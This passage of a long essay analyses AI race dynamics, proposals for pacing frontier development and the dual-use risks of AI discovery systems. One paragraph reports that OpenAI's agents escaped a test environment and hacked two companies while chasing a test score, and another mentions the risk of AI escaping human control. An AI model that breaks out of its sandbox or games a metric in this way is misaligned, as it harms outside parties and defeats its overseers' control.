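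The percentages are not forecasts. An enmity of 1 is far too high for a race to prove a theorem, since OpenAI can hardly have thought Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was as bad as a catastrophe. Real companies also don't choose their precautions once and then wait for a result. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that second movers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

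### If one team refuses to cut corners

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions imply what happens when one team refuses to lower its safety, though they don't work it out themselves. Suppose one team in the first race in the table publicly commits to a safety of 1. Its rival no longer has to take big risks to win, and does best with a safety of about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent. The careful team now wins only one race in three, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its AI always works safely when it wins.

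This happens only if the rival believes the commitment. Once the rival has settled on 0.82, the careful team would gain by secretly cutting its precautions, and a rival that suspects this will cut its own first. A promise that a company can withdraw when the race gets close, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is therefore worth much less than a binding one.

Now suppose the rival is reckless and keeps its safety at 0.2 whatever anyone else does. If the careful team keeps its safety at 1, it almost never wins, and the chance of disaster is 78 per cent. If it lowers its safety to 0.5, it wins about a quarter of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 73 per cent. So a careful builder can sometimes reduce the chance of disaster by taking more risk itself. The reduction is small here because the reckless team still wins most of the time.

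Whether one builder should hold back therefore depends heavily on whether its rivals would respond.

### Well-meaning builders and the unilateralist's curse

Builders can cause harm together even if none of them cares about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can launch a project that affects everybody. Each member wants what is best for everyone and judges independently whether the project would do more good than harm. Some overestimate its value and some underestimate it, but the project goes ahead as soon as one member thinks it is worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

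If each of a group's *N* members has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the probability that at least one does so is $1-(1-p)^N$. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the members' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. In a group of four, somebody would do so about half the time, and in a group of five, 58 per cent.

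In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but his decision was enough to let rabbits overrun much of the country.

If five AI companies honestly ask whether a discovery system is safe enough to build, the one most optimistic about its safety will tend to build first. It should worry that the other four looked at similar evidence and held back. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member of such a group should estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. In their example, where projects are as likely to be harmful as helpful, a person who is the only one deciding should go ahead if the estimated value is above 0, while one of two people should require 0.54 and one of four should require 1.

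The members could also share their evidence, or take a vote and accept the result. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. A vote among AI companies would be harder to hold fairly. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who chose not to gain that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among the companies that can build discovery systems would leave out everyone who stayed away because of the danger.

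The curse applies less neatly to AI companies than to the rabbit example. In the model, a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, but a company that considers itself unusually careful denies this. AI companies also read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. One company is therefore less likely to be much more optimistic than the rest, but they may all be too optimistic, and a vote wouldn't correct that.

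The curse also undermines agreements to stop. If a pause needs every company to take part, the company that sees the least value in it can block it by refusing to join.

### When each builder trusts itself most

A company that believes it is the most careful has an extra reason to hurry. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two builders who are each deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. Waiting gives them time for safety research, which raises the probability that the AI works safely. The first to deploy pays a cost and, if the AI is safe, wins most or all of the prize. If it isn't safe, both builders suffer the same disaster. With *V* for the prize, *S* for the second builder's share of it, *π* for the probability that the AI is safe, *D* for the damage from a disaster and *I* for the cost of deploying, their expected payoffs are:

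*first builder: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*second builder: SπV − (1 − π)D*

The disaster would harm both builders equally, so its severity doesn't affect whether a builder prefers to go first or second. The builder prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Suppose deploying costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each builder 400, and the second builder gets nothing. Each builder wants to go first if the prize is worth at least 12.5. But counting the risk of disaster, the first builder makes an expected loss unless the prize is worth at least 112.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because competition drives builders to deploy at an expected loss. If a disaster would cost each builder 4,000 instead, the region runs from 12.5 to 1,012.5.

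So far both builders are equally careful. Now suppose each thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Each then believes that going first would lower the risk of a disaster costing 400 by ten percentage points, which is worth 40. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the more reason it has to go first. Both builders can reason this way, although at most one can be right that it is more careful than the other.

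Tan gives Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, as examples of people who have justified competing in this way. Amodei disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic leads by example in a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

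Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one builder waits, the other will deploy anyway. If neither deployed, neither would risk the disaster, and the size of the disaster would be a reason to wait. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, and cites other researchers who found that cooperation can be stable if it begins before the race does.

Sharing the prize also makes builders more willing to wait. Hill and Stein found that scooped papers on protein structures received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. If the second builder in the example got 44 per cent of the prize, neither would want to go first unless the prize was worth more than about 104, rather than 12.5. Builders that compete mainly for scientific credit may therefore have less reason to hurry than builders that expect the winner to dominate the world.

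### Firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by modeling two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows with the gap. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end for both.

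If the risk is low, the two firms race. If it is high, they keep to the pace of safety research even though no government makes them. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so either outcome is possible.

Suppose two equally advanced firms could increase their profits by 20 per cent a year by racing, or by 5 per cent a year by slowing to the pace of safety research. They would profit more from slowing together only if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above about 15 per cent a year. Most people would find a much lower risk unacceptable, so firms that think only of their own profits will often race when the public would want them to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

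In their model, the leader pauses while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. This bears on Karpf's objection, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that the head of the company winning the race should not set its pace. He may well be right that Amodei should not write the rules. But the leader's restraint keeps the most advanced AI from getting further ahead of safety research, so a slowdown that left out the leading company would achieve little.

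Fudenberg and Koh also find that a slower pace is harder to keep to when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals makes races more dangerous. But teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to choose a lower one. Firms that can respond to each other need to know what their rivals are doing to tell whether an agreement is being kept. AI companies are more like these firms, since they make new decisions every month. Keeping their best discovery systems in house therefore looks dangerous, because it hides their progress from rivals.

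### Falling behind in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in a simple version of such a race. Participants, in pairs, repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a participant forward one step. Unsafe moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

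A participant who always chose Unsafe would face the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no significant difference, and participants chose Unsafe frequently even when the maximum was 90 per cent. The researchers also expected people who were more willing to take risks in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, but the data did not support that either.

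The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the clearest pattern, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Being ahead did not have the same effect on participants who had just chosen Unsafe.

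Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Hill and Stein's survey is better evidence on that point, because they asked some scientists to imagine a likely rival and others an unlikely one. The setback also harmed only the person who took the risk, whereas a disaster caused by an AI company could harm everyone. And people playing a short game for small stakes have no boards, investors or safety teams to answer to. Still, the most useful finding for a builder is that people respond to what their opponents do, because it suggests that both recklessness and caution can spread.

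### Does racing make rivals race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every field. They mainly discuss the United States and China, but companies often give the same reasons for racing.

The case for racing can be shown with a hypothetical game between two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and one that holds back while the other races gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2 points instead of 3. Supporters of racing also argue that powerful AI could cure diseases sooner, and that safety researchers need the most capable models to study.

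Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to both the scores and the assumption that neither country's choice affects the other's. They think a race is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, because it could lead to an AI that escapes human control or to a war started to stop an enemy from getting AGI first. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Most importantly, they argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that cooperation or deterrence can make it less likely to.

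The points can be used to estimate how much influence a country needs over its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Suppose the rival will race with a probability of 90 per cent if the first country races, and 20 per cent if it holds back. Racing is then worth 2.2 points on average and holding back 2.4. If holding back lowers the rival's probability only to 50 per cent, holding back is worth 1.5 points and racing is better. But if a race is so dangerous that each country gets only 0.5 points from it, racing is worth 0.85, and holding back is better even at 50 per cent. The exact numbers mean little, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say of their own table, but a country that expects a race to be very dangerous can justify restraint with much less influence over its rival.

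The best reply is that a builder who holds back alone may give the lead to somebody less careful. This is most convincing when the rival is already going as fast as it can, because then neither building nor stopping will change the rival's speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. Amodei gives a version of the reply when he writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

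Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could lose a race it had provoked. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side can easily misjudge the other. But the same difficulty also means that neither country can be sure its rival is holding back.

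The reply is only partly convincing when applied to the companies building discovery systems. A rival that is already working its staff and chips as hard as it can may still be able to go faster by testing less, or by using the leader's success to raise more money. OpenAI's rush to the prize problems after the September rumour shows that at least one leading company reacts quickly to news of a rival.

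### Asking for help to slow down together

If every builder would slow down provided the others did, they need an agreement. According to Askell and colleagues, an agreement is easier to reach when companies trust one another, all gain a lot by cooperating, and all lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when the others don't, and gains little by cheating. By these standards, companies should find it easier to agree not to rush to prove theorems than to agree to delay their next models. A company that waits a month before working on a famous conjecture risks losing some credit, while one that delays a new model may lose customers.

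In the summer of 2026, many people at the companies asked for help with the harder kind of agreement. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to improve their score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

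A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

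The lawmakers who were lead authors on three state AI safety laws went further. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all the leading companies to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing development.

The same month, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict chip exports. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law:

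- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test and audit them
- evaluators would work inside the companies
- a speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without pause
- the government would be able to hold back risky training

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. Besides the six-week delay to pretraining, which may put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic may reasonably be unwilling to wait that long while its rivals don't wait at all. But rivals can't learn much from a 14-day wait about whether Anthropic would accept the longer one.

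Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with it about China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so other countries would have to slow down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers some support for thinking a deal is possible. In its model, a government may prefer a moratorium purely out of self-interest if it thinks the harm from losing control of AI could outweigh the advantage of winning.

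### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had already criticised the September proposal. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the companies were free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return, and that liability for harmful products, rather than a system of government approval, should keep them careful. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

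The suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, so Amodei's rules could protect Anthropic from new competitors even if he wants them for other reasons. But in the race model, having fewer competitors usually makes a disaster less likely, so a rule can both reduce the danger and enrich the established companies. The fact that Anthropic would profit from a rule therefore doesn't show that the rule is bad. A better test is how much the rule would burden the company that proposed it. An audit that only newcomers found expensive would burden Anthropic very little, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back considerably, because it has some of the strongest models to use in its own research.

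AI companies that sincerely want to slow down could still need the government's help. Any company can slow down without permission, as Sacks says, but one that does so alone may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break competition laws, which generally forbid rivals to agree to hold back their products. So their freedom to slow down alone doesn't prove that they are not serious, though *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents it as proof.

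Liability would make each company pay for the harm it causes to others. In Tan's model, this could remove the suicide region, but only if the liability is twice the damage that each builder would itself suffer from a disaster. No company could pay that much after a catastrophe, and owners would know this in advance. So liability is likely to work much better against ordinary accidents than against the disasters that worry Amodei.

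### Would any of this cover a system used only for discovery?

Most of these proposals are about AI that helps build better AI, so several would not apply to a company that used its newest model only to prove theorems or study proteins.

| Proposal | What it would restrain | Would it cover a system used only for discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | AI that automates AI research | No |
| The 14-day wait, or 60 to 90 days by law | Using a new model to improve the next one | No |
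| Risk assessment, testing and audits | Powerful models | Yes, if the rules include unreleased models |
| Evaluators inside companies | Work that outsiders could not otherwise see | Yes, at the companies that have them |
| Holding back training | Making the next general model | Yes, because the system would arrive later |
| Product liability | Products that harm people | Hardly, if the company publishes results but sells no access |

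Evaluators inside the companies would help most with discovery systems. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a company had set an unreleased model to work on encryption or dangerous proteins, and could confirm to rivals that the company was keeping an agreement. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would provide neither check.

The speed limit would allow a company to run a new model on the Riemann hypothesis the day the model finished training. That may be a sensible exception, since a proof in number theory is unlikely to make the next model more dangerous. But in computer science, scientific work is hard to separate from work that improves AI. If a company uses its model to find a faster way to solve a large class of equations, and the method also makes training cheaper, the company has made a scientific discovery and improved its next model at the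 same time. A regulator would have to decide which of the two the company was working on.

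## When is faster discovery worth the added danger?

Helpful science is as hard to separate from dangerous science as science is from AI research. A builder may want only cures and theorems, and may train its system to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge behind a cure can also help somebody cause a disease. Building the system sooner therefore brings both the benefits and the dangers sooner, and may uncover some dangers that nobody else would have found.

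### Why understanding cuts both ways

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that deep enough knowledge of how nature works is always dual-use. His standard example, in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025), is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. People probably couldn't have had the first two without making the third possible. Similarly, doctors who use altered viruses to deliver gene therapy have to learn how to control side effects and the immune response, and *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) points out that people who can make a system safer can very often use the same control to make it more dangerous.

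A well-behaved system doesn't solve this problem, in his view, because other people will build badly behaved ones. Which questions count as dangerous depends on social agreement, and armies, drug companies and open-source groups will each draw the line differently. The methods used to build the careful system also help these groups build their own. Restrictions are also cheap to remove. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model so that it gave far more help with dangerous pathogens.

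Nielsen worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a technology so cheap and easy to make that a small group could end humanity with it. Bostrom named this possibility the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, though his version also covers expensive technologies. Nobody knows of such a recipe, but Nielsen thinks it very likely that some exist, partly because experts have often missed dangers. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged how one ingredient would behave.

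The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that excellent scientists can be badly wrong, but the bomb took a superpower to build, so it is weak evidence that cheap recipes for mass destruction exist. Nielsen admits that people's intuitions about whether they exist differ according to their training, and he treats whether deeper understanding does more good than harm as an empirical question. So far the balance looks good. He also objects to his own argument that someone in 5000 BC would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved enough to prevent it.

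He answers that institutions may not keep up if discovery becomes ten or a hundred times faster. Protection can be expensive even against a danger people have known for millennia. In 2014 Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

Nielsen also doubts that technologies are inevitable, which matters a great deal if a builder's defense is that others would soon build the same system. He argues that the number of possible designs grows so quickly that people will never invent most of them. Many companies are trying to settle the same famous conjectures, but perhaps nobody is looking for a particular lethal design. A rival may finish a similar system a month later and still not find that design for a century. If the first system happens to find it, the builder can't assume the harm would have happened anyway.

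People can sometimes agree not to build something dangerous. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. In 2024 many of them published a warning in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and gave up the work. They were a small community with little money at stake, so stopping was easier for them than it would be for AI companies.

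### Weak keys and an undisclosed flaw

Cryptography offers a real but mild example. RSA, a widely used method of encrypting messages and signing documents, relies on keys that are hard to work out, and longer keys are harder. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and to work out the keys themselves. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. American standards had ruled out the shorter keys for new signatures since the end of 2013, so the added danger falls mainly on people with neglected equipment, who now have a better reason to replace it.

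A more serious case followed within a month. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that American agencies had warned three days earlier that discoveries by AI companies affected some systems now in use but did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Nobody has named the systems. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that outsiders do not know whether the flaws weaken the systems or break them completely.

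If one company had refused to look, the other would still have found weaknesses, which is evidence that companies in a dangerous field can be replaceable. But both companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't work out how long a refusal would have delayed discovery.

The companies argue that the flaws were always there and that finding them early gives defenders time. They are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than planned. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

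Their argument is good when defenders already have a replacement. Suppose switching takes 18 months and attackers would find the flaw on their own in two years. If defenders are warned today, they finish six months before the attackers succeed. Without a warning, they may not start until the attacks do, which leaves them exposed for 18 months. Even if news of the flaw helps attackers find it in one year, defenders are exposed for only six months. OpenAI's response to the September rumour suggests that a warning can speed up attackers that much. Switching doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. The argument is also weaker for a new pathogen if a vaccine would take ten years, because people would be exposed for much longer.

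One piece of research can also produce both worrying and reassuring results. In November Anthropic gave cryptographers a collection of results on lattice cryptography, including a new attack on the family of lattices that several of the newer American standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that at the sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far beyond reach. It would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. The cryptographers still expect someone to improve the attack, and they recommend adopting schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break everything. Other results in the collection strengthened the theory behind a second family of lattices. If Anthropic had avoided the subject, people would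 have had neither the attack nor that reassurance.

### Does proving theorems speed up AI research?

A discovery system could also add danger less directly, by helping people build more powerful AI sooner. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so the uranium isn't an immediate danger, but the same equipment could enrich it further. The comparison is more alarming than it looks, because reaching 15 per cent takes well over three-quarters of the work of reaching 90. Physicists can calculate that share, but nobody knows how to calculate how far a system that proves a theorem has come towards automating AI research.

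Part of his claim is clearly right. The training method works wherever a program can score the results, and that includes parts of AI research, such as making code run faster. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes computer programs and keeps improving those that score best. It found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. It also sped up part of the software for training the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 per cent, or less than a day on a three-month run. Another of the company's systems, AlphaChip, arranges the parts of a chip in hours rather than the weeks or months engineers would take, and has helped design several generations of Google's AI chips.

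The larger claim, that such methods will automate AI research as a whole, is harder to assess. Many AI experiments are more like laboratory work than proofs. They use a lot of expensive computing power, their results are noisy, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If researchers spend 60 per cent of their time on ideas and code and 40 per cent waiting for experiments, a system that did the first part instantly would make research only two and a half times as fast. That would still be a huge change, and the speedup could be greater if the system learned to choose better experiments and so needed fewer.

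To test directly whether training on proofs makes a model better at AI research, researchers could train one copy of a model further on proofs and another for just as long on something else, then compare them on AI research. If the copy trained on proofs did better, that would strongly support Yudkowsky's view. Without such a test, success in both fields may only show that better general models are better at most things. If so, a ban on theorem proving would do little to slow AI research, because companies would keep improving general models for other reasons.

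How a builder uses its model matters more than whether the model can prove theorems. If a company trains a stronger model for mathematics and then lets its own engineers use it, the company has sped up AI research, whatever its original purpose.

### Can a system stay in safe fields?

Developers can restrict a system by leaving a subject out of its training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained a biology model called Evo 2 on roughly 128,000 genomes but left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As a result, the model does extremely badly when asked for a virus that infects humans. But the developers released the model and its training code, and warned that further training might get round the restriction. Nielsen thinks this is almost certainly quick and easy. Some people also have a legitimate reason to retrain the model, since gene therapy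 relies on viruses that can enter human cells. A company that doesn't release its model could maintain such a restriction for much longer.

It is also hard to know which subjects are safe. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory. In 1977 it became the basis of RSA encryption, which armies and banks have since relied on. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an essay that mostly favours faster progress, gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who might have guessed that their work could lead to large explosives but learned only later that it would produce weapons able to destroy whole cities.

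A rough boundary can still help a builder whose rivals are only months behind, because the harmful uses of a theorem are easier to foresee over a few months than over decades. Most pure mathematics is safe for that long. Cryptography and virus design are different because people are ready to use new results in those fields immediately.

Companies also can't restrict a system well without exploring the subjects they want to keep it out of. A company that never tests its model on cryptography doesn't know what customers could do with it, which is part of why Anthropic and OpenAI test theirs. Both have continued the research while limiting access to the findings, tightening security and strengthening their models' safeguards.

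A developer could also let the system work on a wide range of problems and have people examine its results before anyone publishes them. OpenAI released 722 papers on one day in October. If an expert needed two hours to check each one for dangerous uses, nine experts could finish in about four weeks. The company could easily afford this, and most of the theorems could easily wait. But the experts would miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and anyone who stole the model could still use it.

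### Progress on a curve that ends

Even a system that sped up good and bad discoveries equally might do harm overall. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines moving all of civilisation's progress forward by one year, including its science, economy and morals. If life keeps improving, people from then on always have the quality of life that would otherwise have come a year later. This usual argument for faster progress leaves out what happens when humanity's history ends.

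Suppose, for example, that humanity has five years left, and that quality of life starts at 10 and rises by 1 each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 |
| A year ahead, end date fixed | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 50 |

If an asteroid will end humanity on a certain date, progress replaces a year at 10 with a year at 15. If humanity will die out because of something it invents, progress also brings that invention a year sooner, so people live through the same years as before except the first. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one fewer song.

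Ord argues that the long record of progress making life better can't settle whether faster progress is good, because it doesn't show whether progress also brings humanity's end closer. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely or conclude that progress is bad. Economists often miss his point because they model a future with no end or give less weight to people in the future. Giving future people less weight can make faster progress look good even when it shortens history, which Ord finds troubling.

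*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies from the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and confined to one planet, while one that survives until an outside event ends it has probably spread widely and lasted much longer. Most of the value therefore lies in worlds where an outside event fixes the end date, and faster progress helps in those worlds. The essay concludes that we should act as if we live in one of them, even if both kinds of world are equally likely.

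Ord's curve allows a more exact version of this reply. Let *p* be the probability that progress brings the end forward. Moving ahead by a year always costs one year at today's quality, and with probability 1 − *p* it adds a year at the final quality. So it is worth doing when:

*(1 − p) × final quality > today's quality*

In the five-year example, *p* has to be below one-third. If life in the last year would be ten times as good as now, *p* only has to be below 90 per cent. The reply is therefore strong if the distant future could be wonderful. But the essay measures the total value of each kind of world, and the choice depends on how much one extra year of progress adds to that value. If a civilisation lasted a billion years but stopped improving after the first thousand, being a year ahead would add only the difference between a year at the plateau and a year today, however long the plateau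 lasted.

The essay also summarises an argument by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that faster progress can lower the total risk. If each stage of technology is dangerous for as long as people remain in it, they should pass through it quickly. Suppose ten stages each last ten years and carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The total risk is about 10 per cent, and moving twice as fast halves that risk. Richer people may also be willing to spend more on safety. But if the danger comes from making each new discovery rather than from living with it, moving faster only brings the same risks sooner.

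A discovery system would speed up mathematics and some sciences much more than courts, treaties or hospital building. If people need those slower areas to control new dangers, the result could be worse than Ord's uniform advance. It could be better if the system mostly found vaccines and repaired software.

### Who counts, and for how much

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom begins with what looks like the best possible reason to hurry. If people could one day fill the nearby galaxies, every second of delay loses a vast number of lives that somebody could have lived. But galaxies last for billions of years, and no realistic delay lasts more than decades. The delay worth accepting to make humanity safer is roughly:

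*acceptable delay ≈ reduction in the risk of extinction × length of the future*

With a future of a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. By the same reasoning, arriving three months earlier is worth an added risk of no more than 1 in 4 billion. Both figures depend on counting a future life as much as a present one, even if the person who would have lived it never exists to miss it.

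His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) drops that assumption and considers only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore lengthen their lives on average whenever:

*(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40*

Bostrom calculates that developing superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people now alive if the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97 per cent, assuming that success would greatly extend their lives. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something.

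That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If people could wait a year and make it safer, they would accept far less risk. About 0.7 per cent of the population dies in a year, and on Bostrom's figures those people would lose the chance of 1,400 years of life. With a 20 per cent initial chance of catastrophe, waiting is still worth it if a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Bostrom includes safety progress in his fuller models, and for many of their settings he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. His numbers depend heavily on a medical revolution that no discovery system has yet begun.

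The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept for the sake of higher incomes. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly risk *δ* of ending humanity, and society can stop using it at any time. It should stop when:

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people whose consumption is $c$. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. Suppose AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk that everyone dies, so that society should stop using it when $v(c)$ reaches 10. If doubling people's income is worth the same to them however rich they are, $v(c)$ reaches 10 after 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold in that time, with a one in three chance that everyone dies. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists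 believe, society should stop after four or five years, when the total risk is about 4 per cent.

Jones finds that people should accept much more danger if AI also helps them live longer, because another decade of life stays valuable even to a rich person who would gain little from another car. If only years of life counted, doubling everyone's remaining years would be worth any risk below 50 per cent. A company that promises cures therefore has a better case for taking risks than one that promises cheaper goods, provided it delivers the cures before somebody else does.

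Matt Clancy, another economist, studies science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He compares the world with one in which science stops for a year, so that later gains in health and income arrive late, but so does a period in which new biological knowledge makes engineered pandemics more likely. In outline:

*value of a year of science ≈ gains in health and income − deaths from added pandemics − added chance of collapse × value of the future*
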